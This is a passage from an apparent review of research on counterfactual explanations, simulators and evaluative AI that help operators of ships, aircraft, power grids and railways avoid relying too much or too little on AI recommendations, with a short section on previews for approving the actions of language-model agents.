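The net gain depended on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had been right in 80 of 100 cases and people had changed their behaviour by the same percentages, counterfactuals would have led them to reject about 9 more wrong outputs but also about 16 more right ones, which would have reduced the number of right decisions. At these rates, counterfactuals help only if the AI is right less than about 70% of the time. People would probably behave differently with an AI that is usually right, so this calculation isn't a forecast. But the AI model in the study performed much better in ordinary testing than in the eight chosen cases, so therapists who used it at work would see far fewer wrong outputs.

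When the AI was right, seeing its output with either kind of explanation tended to improve people's judgements. Only the laypeople with highlighted features improved significantly at the usual 5% level. When it was wrong, people judged worse after seeing its output than before. The table gives the drop in their F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100:

| Drop in F1 after a wrong output | Highlighted features | With counterfactuals added |
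|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

The benefit looks smaller in these drops than in the counts. Laypeople with counterfactuals accepted 28 fewer of the 50 wrong outputs, but their F1 score fell by only 4 points less. The difference in counts is based only on people's final decisions with each version, whereas the F1 drops measure how each group's decisions changed after seeing the AI's output. Part of the difference in counts may therefore have existed before anyone saw that output, for example because some videos were easier to judge. People who rejected a wrong score may also have often chosen another wrong one.

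The average decision took 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 without, and therapists needed 21 seconds more. Participants rated the version with counterfactuals as less useful, more frustrating and more work, but equal numbers preferred each version overall. One therapist said the text "could be more confusing".

Average trust was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without. Lee and Chew see this as a possible benefit, because the AI was right in only 37.5% of cases and 45 is closer to that. But people answered whether they could trust the AI's scores or analysis, not how often they thought it was right. They may also have trusted the system less simply because they disliked the text.

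With only 17 participants, the study can't establish how large the effect is. Each person made eight decisions, and decisions by the same person are not independent, so the 136 decisions are weaker evidence than 136 independent ones would be. Laypeople account for 24 of the 29 additional right decisions, and the therapists' gain of 5 in 56 was not significant at the 5% level. Participants saw the counterfactuals in addition to the chart, so the study also can't show whether the content of the counterfactuals made people more careful or whether any additional text would have done the same. The results justify repeating the experiment with more therapists and an AI that is usually right, but they are not yet strong enough to expect counterfactuals to improve therapists' decisions.

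### Arguments against the AI's answer

If an explanation makes people more sceptical of both right and wrong recommendations, a designer might show it only to people who trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this idea with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. On each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

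Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how much they relied on it for the next problem. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers had a language model write counter-explanations, which give one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong without rejecting it entirely. Counter-explanations aren't counterfactuals, because they don't describe a changed input or the result of another action. But a rollout in which the operator's own plan goes well would serve much the same purpose.

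One group saw counter-explanations only when their trust was above 8, a second always saw them, and a third never did. When trust was high, selective counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% compared with showing none, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Always showing them worked less well. With an AI whose stated confidence was too high, people with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who never did.

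Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. This is plausible because the AI was right on roughly two-thirds of the problems, so most counter-explanations would have been arguments against correct answers, which gives readers some reason to start skipping them. But they did not measure how closely people read.

The groups may also have differed because the comparison covers only moments of high trust, and seeing counter-explanations can itself change trust. Someone who has read 20 arguments against the AI and still rates their trust in it 9 out of 10 may already have been unusually trusting. With 20 to 30 people per group, a few such participants could noticeably affect the result.

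Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In another experiment, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance, although they received no new information.

The method also worked when the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a real language model for science questions. They used Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When people's trust was high, the system showed arguments for the other answer, and over-reliance was 42%, compared with 56% without intervention. When their trust was low, it showed arguments for the AI's answer, and under-reliance was 44%, compared with 65% without intervention.

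An employer would find this hard to copy. A busy operator is unlikely to rate their trust after every decision, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from how the previous problems had gone. Their best estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with reported trust and were poor at detecting when trust was high or low. Participants also learned the correct answer straight away, whereas an operator may never find out whether a rejected recommendation would have worked.

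Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. A system that counts any trust above 8 as excessive would keep presenting counterarguments even when the operator's trust is justified.

### When people bother to check

A forced pause gives people time to check a recommendation, but they still have to decide that checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and accept an AI's answer unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth it. In its simplest form, the idea is that people check if

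c < p × L

where c is the cost of checking, p is the probability that the check will reveal and correct an error, and L is the cost of that error. People don't calculate this consciously, and they act on what they believe p to be.

This could explain why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list is about as much work as estimating the calories without help, so the explanation hardly lowers c.

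Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was usually the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve by eye, it reduced over-reliance and also improved accuracy.
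- When the explanation gave the path in words, as a list such as "left, up, right", over-reliance was about the same as with no explanation.
- When the part of the path after the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.
- Over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.
- People gave up more pay to get the highlighted path in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

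The payments fit the inequality well. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, checking is worth at most 10 cents if a correct answer earns 50 cents, and at most 0.2 cents if it earns 1 cent. The experiment with forgone pay also matters because it measured how much people valued an explanation separately from whether they over-relied. Without that separate measurement, anyone could account for an explanation that failed to reduce over-reliance by saying afterwards that it must have been too hard to check.

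The account did not predict every result. The researchers had expected highlighting to help in medium mazes too, but it did not, and they suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. The perfect result with the blue path is also weak evidence about real systems, because an AI that could mark where its path went through a wall could have avoided the mistake. The mazes were a game with small stakes, and some participants enjoyed solving them, which may have made them more willing to check.

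The results from stroke rehabilitation could fit the account, even though written counterfactuals took longer to read and people accepted fewer wrong outputs with them. Participants had already made their own judgement before they saw the AI's. If the text confused them, the easiest response was to keep that judgement, whether the AI was right or wrong. This would also explain why they accepted fewer right outputs. Lee and Chew prefer the explanation that counterfactuals made people think more analytically, and the data don't rule that out.

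For operators, the loss from a missed error (L) can be enormous, which should encourage checking, but the probability that the AI is wrong (p) can be tiny. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and each check takes ten seconds, an operator needs nearly three hours of checking for every error found. That may be worthwhile on a ship, but an operator could understandably stop after the first few hundred checks. Time pressure also raises the effort of checking (c). Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

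### A rollout that is easy to watch

Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the highlighted path through the maze to a chess program that shows how the game would continue after its proposed move. A rollout similarly shows a ship's officer what would happen next, and a speeded-up animation of two ships passing takes a few seconds to watch. The maze results might therefore seem to suggest that rollouts would reduce over-reliance.

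But the path in the maze was easy to check as well as watch, because the walls were on the same screen. An officer can check a rollout this easily only if the planner's mistake is visible in it. For example, if the proposed course crosses a shoal the officer knows about, a few seconds of watching may be enough to prevent an accident.

If the simulator has the other vessel's speed wrong, both rollouts may still look reasonable. To find the error, the officer has to compare the speed with the radar or call the other ship, which takes as much effort as it did without the rollout. The officer might even become less likely to check, because watching the ships pass safely will probably lower the officer's estimate of p and make checking seem less worthwhile, although the real probability of an error hasn't changed. The maze experiments could not detect this effect, because the maze on the screen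 was always the real maze.

A designer who accepts the cost-benefit account should therefore make the simulator's assumptions easy to check, as well as making its results easy to watch. The display could show the other vessel's assumed speed and course next to the latest radar reading, and mark any radar contact that the simulation leaves out. An officer could then quickly notice that the simulation omits a fishing boat, much as people in the experiments noticed a path that went through a wall.

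## Counterfactuals and simulators in operators' work

Designers of tools for operators have to decide who chooses the alternatives to the system's recommendation. The system can choose one and explain why its recommendation is better, or the operator can compare several options and ask what would follow from each. The first design takes less of the operator's time, but the second is more likely to answer the operator's actual question.

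### Explaining a ship's manoeuvre before it begins

Jose and colleagues built the first kind of system for ships. They started from an existing planner, which generates candidate manoeuvres by adding a constant change of speed and course to what the autopilot would do. For each candidate, the planner predicts how the ship and the other vessels will move, and adds up several costs:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

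Here S is the situation, τ is the candidate manoeuvre, and each f is one cost. The costs cover collision risk, compliance with the international collision regulations, departures from the autopilot's speed and course, and changes from the ship's previous speed and course. The planner proposes the candidate with the lowest total cost and repeats the calculation every five seconds.

The explanation compares this proposal with two foils. One is the original route, which the ship would follow if the planner did nothing. The other is the best-scoring candidate with a particular characteristic, such as a port turn or a reduced speed. An operator could choose the characteristic, but in this study the researchers chose, for each encounter, one they thought a seafarer would be likely to ask about.

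For each foil, the program considers only the costs on which the proposal does better, and selects the one with the largest difference:

selected cost = the f with the largest f(S, foil) − f(S, proposal)

Suppose there are only three costs:

| | Collision risk | Rule breaches | Deviation from route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Original route | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Port turn | 3 | 8 | 3 | 14 |

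The proposal's collision cost is 18 lower than the original route's, so the display gives collision risk as the reason. Its collision cost is only 1 lower than the port turn's, but its rule cost is 8 lower, so the display gives rule compliance as the reason. A cost of 20 means little to an officer, so the program converts the selected cost into something familiar, such as the closest distance between the two ships or the relevant rule's number, and inserts it into a ready-made sentence.

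Unlike a side-by-side display of two rollouts, this explanation uses the costs that the planner compared. In the example, removing either selected cost would have changed the planner's choice. Without the rule cost, for instance, the port turn would total 6 and beat the proposal. But the program doesn't check whether the costs it selects make this difference. If a foil were worse by 10 on collision risk and by 9 on rules, and equal on deviation, the officer would read only about collision risk, although the planner would have rejected the foil for the rule breaches alone.

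The display also never mentions that the proposal deviates more from the route than either alternative. It can't, because the program discards every cost on which the proposal does worse. An officer who is already late might want to know about the detour. A designer could add the proposal's worst cost to the display, or calculate how much more deviation would have to matter before the planner changed its choice. If the deviation costs were k times as high, the proposal would total 2 + 5k and the original route would still total 20. The planner would therefore keep to the route once k exceeded 3.6. (The port turn would be more expensive than both at that point.)

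The officer needs the explanation before the manoeuvre starts. The program therefore simulates all the vessels five seconds ahead, reruns the planner, and repeats this until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. If that happens after 24 repetitions, the officer can have almost two minutes to read the explanation. The program stops searching at a time limit, because predictions further ahead are less reliable.

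An explanation produced this way depends on a forecast of the planner's decision. If another vessel turns in the meantime, the planner may propose a different manoeuvre from the one the officer has read about. The study could not show how often this happens, because the other vessels moved in straight lines and the planner had their exact positions.

### What four officers thought

All four mariners in the study held, or had held, certificates for senior deck officers. Each watched videos of four encounters in calm conditions, two with one other vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the videos.

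The officers accepted 12 of the planner's 16 proposals. They made three of the four refusals in an encounter with two oncoming vessels, where they wanted to contact the other crews and choose a manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule. The planner cannot arrange such an exception by radio, and an explanation based on rule compliance is of little use to an officer who plans to do so.

The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide whether to accept. Jose and colleagues also report a higher workload, but they inferred this from a question about how the explanations affected the officers' ability to react quickly.

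The officers' comments suggest that the benefit of the explanations depends on the encounter. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the trajectory on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships are involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One said that alternatives with reduced speed were unnecessary because navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so designers who expect officers to ask about slowing down may often be wrong.

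Four people are enough to find problems with a display, but too few to estimate how many officers would like it. If half of all officers found the explanations useful, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that four chosen at random all did. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty.

More importantly, nobody judged the encounters without explanations, and the researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong. The study therefore can't show whether the explanations improved decisions. Jose and colleagues rightly call it exploratory, but their conclusion that it "demonstrated" an effective method goes too far.

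### Evidence for and against each option

Miller, who wrote the survey of how people explain things, argued in 2023 that AI recommendations take control away from the people who have to decide and don't fit the way people make decisions. He proposed "evaluative AI", which helps a person assess hypotheses or options by giving evidence for and against each one, instead of recommending one and defending it.

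In the ship example, an evaluative display would describe all three manoeuvres. The starboard turn has a low collision risk and breaks no rule, but has the longest detour. The original route needs no detour but is dangerous. The port turn has a shorter detour than the starboard turn and is almost as safe, but breaks a rule. The officer would learn about the detour, which the other display left out, and could ask for the same information about a fourth manoeuvre.

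An evaluative display gives the officer more to read. Three options with three costs each make nine facts, while the contrastive display gives only two reasons. An evaluative display also does not protect against a faulty simulator, because an error shared by the planner and the explanation can distort the evidence about every option.

### Pilots choosing an airport

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) compares recommendations with a less directive kind of support. In the study, 32 professional pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and had to decide where to land when they could not continue to their destination. A tablet beside them listed the surrounding airports, with each one's runways and weather, the time to reach it and the fuel left on arrival. The time and fuel figures are simple action counterfactuals, because they are predictions of what would happen if the pilot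 flew to that airport.

Each pilot used one of four versions:

- The baseline version showed only the table, and only after an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also suggested up to three airports, and highlighted in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely met or failed.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, but never recommended one.
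- The combined version gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the proposed airport and checking it. They hoped continuous support would help pilots reason forwards from the situation. The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand, but it used so many criteria that pilots would still have found it hard to work out why an airport scored well.

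The researchers tested for over-reliance with a flight to Hamburg, where the airport closed about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual substitute. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the system had no information about traffic. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering this.

| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
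|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation group was significantly more over-reliant than the baseline group (p = 0.02). This is reasonable evidence that recommendations led pilots to overlook the traffic, although it comes from one scenario with one kind of error.

The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the baseline. Applying their test to the table gives p-values of about 0.30 for recommendations versus continuous support and 0.16 for recommendations versus the combination, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

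Highlights can also steer people. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runway or did not mention it. Many pilots with the other versions also thought the runway was safe but found the red hard to ignore. An evaluative display could have the same problem if its colours make a minor drawback look serious.

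Another scenario shows how hard it is to test people on wrong recommendations. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected the participants to disagree with it, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI support, because it was about ten minutes closer.

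### How long the pilots took

Recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to. After an engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the baseline, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both combined. The 85-second difference was not significant at the usual 5% level.

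In the heart-attack scenario, the combined group was 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, but the difference was again not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.073). Many pilots in the combined group had already planned to use Casablanca in an urgent case, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, decision times did not differ significantly between the versions.

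These results suggest that it may be best to show operators alternatives before they need them. But the preparation has to fit the emergency. Pilots who had prepared for an urgent landing had little use for those plans when Hamburg closed, because they needed an airport near their destination.

### Questions the pilots asked

Some pilots changed the system's criteria to see whether it would then recommend the airport they preferred. In effect, they were looking for an input counterfactual by hand. Those who succeeded took the result as confirmation of their choice, which is risky, because the system will recommend almost any airport if the pilot relaxes enough criteria. One pilot could not get the system to recommend the airport he wanted, and this made him reconsider.

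The pilots' main concern was what the figures included. Of the 32 pilots, 17 wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport. Thirty said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have to collect from several places. A simulator for operators may therefore be useful mainly because it puts the consequences of each option on one screen, if it also shows what it leaves out.

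Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Each pilot worked alone, whereas airliners have two pilots, and some of the usual tools were missing. With eight pilots per version, the study could detect only large differences.

### Plans for the Dutch power grid

GridOptions, a tool for the Dutch grid operator TenneT, offers operators a choice of plans. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that operators check each evening whether the next day's power flows will overload any lines. One cheap remedy is to change the connections inside a substation, where power lines meet at metal bars called busbars. A switch called a coupler joins the bars, and opening it makes the power take different routes through the grid. Each plan specifies the connections for every hour of the day.

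Operators want low loads on the lines, few switching operations and few open couplers, and these goals conflict. They also want to avoid overloads if any single part of the grid fails, a requirement known as N-1. The tool covers nine substations and works as follows:

1. A fast approximate calculation finds the load on each line for every permitted configuration and hour, with and without a failure.
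2. The program keeps configurations that stay within safety limits for many consecutive hours.
3. It assigns random weights to the goals, finds the best plans for those weights, and repeats this with other weights.
4. It groups plans that use the same substations and picks representatives from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30 plans.
5. The simulator that TenneT uses in its daily operations recalculates these plans more precisely.

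The operator can then compare the plans in a table that shows the highest line load, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers for each hour. Each plan is an action counterfactual for a whole day. The table also includes the default plan, which keeps all couplers closed. Operators prefer this plan when it is safe.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. This is evidence that the plans are good, but not that the table helps operators choose between them. The researchers do not report an experiment with operators, although operators helped develop the tool.

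For the first, simpler version in the control room, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, because generating new plans every day took too long and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. TenneT staff would update the list about once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. The operational simulator still calculated the effects of the listed plans each day. Familiar plans are easier to judge, but a fixed list may leave out the best plan for an unusual day.

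### Options missing from the list

Operators can't choose a plan that the program failed to find, and they may not realise that a better one exists. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, address this problem with a method that finds every efficient plan within set limits. A plan is efficient if no other plan is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. For example:

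| Plan | Highest load if one part fails | Changes of connections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 112% | 0 |
| B | 96% | 2 |
| C | 97% | 3 |
| D | 90% | 4 |

Plans A, B and D are efficient because, compared with any other plan, each has a lower load or needs fewer changes. An operator who cares only about these two goals has no reason to choose C, since B has a lower load and needs fewer changes. The operator has to decide whether D's lower load is worth making two more changes than B requires.

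With 100 configurations to choose from in each of 24 hours, there are 10⁴⁸ possible plans, which is far too many to check. But operators want few changes, and a day with at most three changes can be divided into blocks of hours in only 2,048 ways. The program can choose the best configuration for each block separately, because a plan's highest load is the highest load in any of its blocks. It repeats this for different limits on the number of open couplers and for different amounts of time in the default configuration.

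On real data from a very congested day, the method found all the efficient plans in under three minutes, not counting the load calculations done beforehand. Some of these plans, which an evolutionary search had missed, made few changes and had no calculated overloads. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare the method with GridOptions, so it is unclear whether TenneT's operators are missing such plans. The calculation is also approximate and does not check voltages, so a plan that looks safe in the table would still need a more precise simulation.

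Engineers can check a rejected grid plan afterwards, unlike a simulated ship manoeuvre. The next day, they know how much power each plant supplied and each region used. These amounts probably depend very little on which couplers were open, so the engineers can calculate the loads that the rejected plan would have produced. Viebahn and colleagues list evaluation with such real-time data as a future improvement. It would reveal errors in the forecasts but not in the grid model, because the original calculation and the check both use that model.

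### Letting operators test their own ideas

GridOptions lets operators compare the tool's plans, but not yet add their own. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as an application of evaluative AI and suggests letting engineers enter a plan and compare it directly with those on the list. The paper also suggests an alert when the tool proposes a measure that operators have not seen before.

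Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that evaluative AI mitigates over-reliance and under-reliance, but give no data from operators to support this. Half of the pilots with continuous support also overlooked the traffic in Hanover, which is a reason for caution.

An earlier grid demonstration let people test actions themselves, but only those the AI had suggested. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), the operator receives a ranked list of changes to the grid, tries them in a load-flow simulation, and makes the final choice. The operator can therefore check a suggestion, though the ranking could still draw attention to the first item.

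In an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), giving users control over the counterfactuals increased their workload without improving their objective understanding, perhaps because someone who doesn't understand an AI may not know which questions would be informative. One of the ship's officers suggested a good default alternative that the operator can replace, which might avoid some of the extra work.

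People can also give counterfactuals to the AI, by telling it what would have changed their own judgement. In a study with 44 participants, this did not bring the AI's judgements closer to theirs. When experts can state firm rules, the simpler approach of adding those rules to the program may work better. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid configurations to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints for the optimisation program. If an operator refuses a configuration for a reason that applies generally, the program can stop proposing others with the same fault.

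### Grids, railways and air traffic

The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and uses an open simulator for each field, so researchers can test an assistant without risk to a real network.

The project's official report for October 2024 to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists several tools relevant to operators. They include visual what-if tools, software that simulates an AI agent's actions, and a program that suggests how to divide airspace into sectors and lets people steer the search. The project has also built a shared interface that displays AI recommendations with information about the situation.

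Another component predicts when an AI agent is likely to fail, which could be at least as useful to an operator as an additional explanation. If the system flagged 50 of every 1,000 recommendations and most errors were among them, the operator could concentrate on those 50. But the operator might then stop checking the other 950, so the flags would need to catch nearly all serious errors.

The project has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, as well as procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The CORDIS report gives no results from tests of the tools with operators. It reports that a new agent outperformed others trained by reinforcement learning, but this does not show whether people make better decisions with the agent.

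By February 2026, the project had tested the individual components of its assistant for grid operators, according to Bessa's slides in *AINETUS*. The project planned to combine them in April 2026 on a computer at RTE, the French grid operator. This would be a step towards realistic trials, but short of using the assistant in RTE's control room.

### Approving what a language-model agent does

A person who approves the actions of a language-model agent is also an operator. The agent might propose to delete files, change a database or send an email, and the person can allow or refuse each action. A preview of the consequences would give the person an action counterfactual in time to prevent the action.

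For some actions, a preview can be very accurate. For example, a program can run a deletion on a copy of the files and list what disappears. If the agent proposes to delete "old backups" and the list includes this year's accounts, the person can easily see the mistake. The copy has to match the real files, and someone has to prevent the trial run from affecting anything outside the copy.

An email is harder to preview, because its consequences depend on how people respond. Another language model could predict the reply, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. A designer should at least clearly distinguish such predictions from effects that a program has calculated.

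So far, few if any published studies seem to have tested whether such previews lead people to refuse the right actions. A useful test would include harmful actions whose effects appear in the preview and others whose effects don't. It would also have to count refusals of harmless actions and last long enough for people to get used to approving.

### What operators use now

GridOptions is the only one of these systems that the sources describe as in regular use. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was supporting decisions in a control room and called it one of the first AI-based tools of its kind to do so.

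*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot of another system, for dispatchers at DB InfraGO, the company that runs most of Germany's railway network. Its existing software could already detect conflicts between trains, but dispatchers relied on experience to resolve them. The new assistant recommends how to resolve them, especially when many occur at once. During the pilot, its recommendations appeared separately from the central control system, and the company planned to integrate them later.

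The other systems were still prototypes or research methods when their developers described them:

| System | Purpose | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Planning the next day's grid connections | In use at TenneT |
| ADA-PMB | Resolving conflicts between trains | Pilot in 2025 |
| AI4REALNET's assistant | Managing a power grid | Components tested, combined trial planned for April 2026 |
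| Groeneveld and colleagues' method | Finding all efficient grid plans | Tested on real grid data |
| Zhang and colleagues' assistant | Choosing an airport | Mock-up tested by 32 pilots in a flight simulator |
| Jose and colleagues' explanations | Supervising collision avoidance | Prototype shown to four officers in videos |

TenneT's operators plan the evening before and can wait about an hour for the tool's results. They have time to read a table of plans and examine the most promising ones in detail. A ship's officer or a pilot may have only a few minutes, so a display that works for TenneT may be too slow for them.
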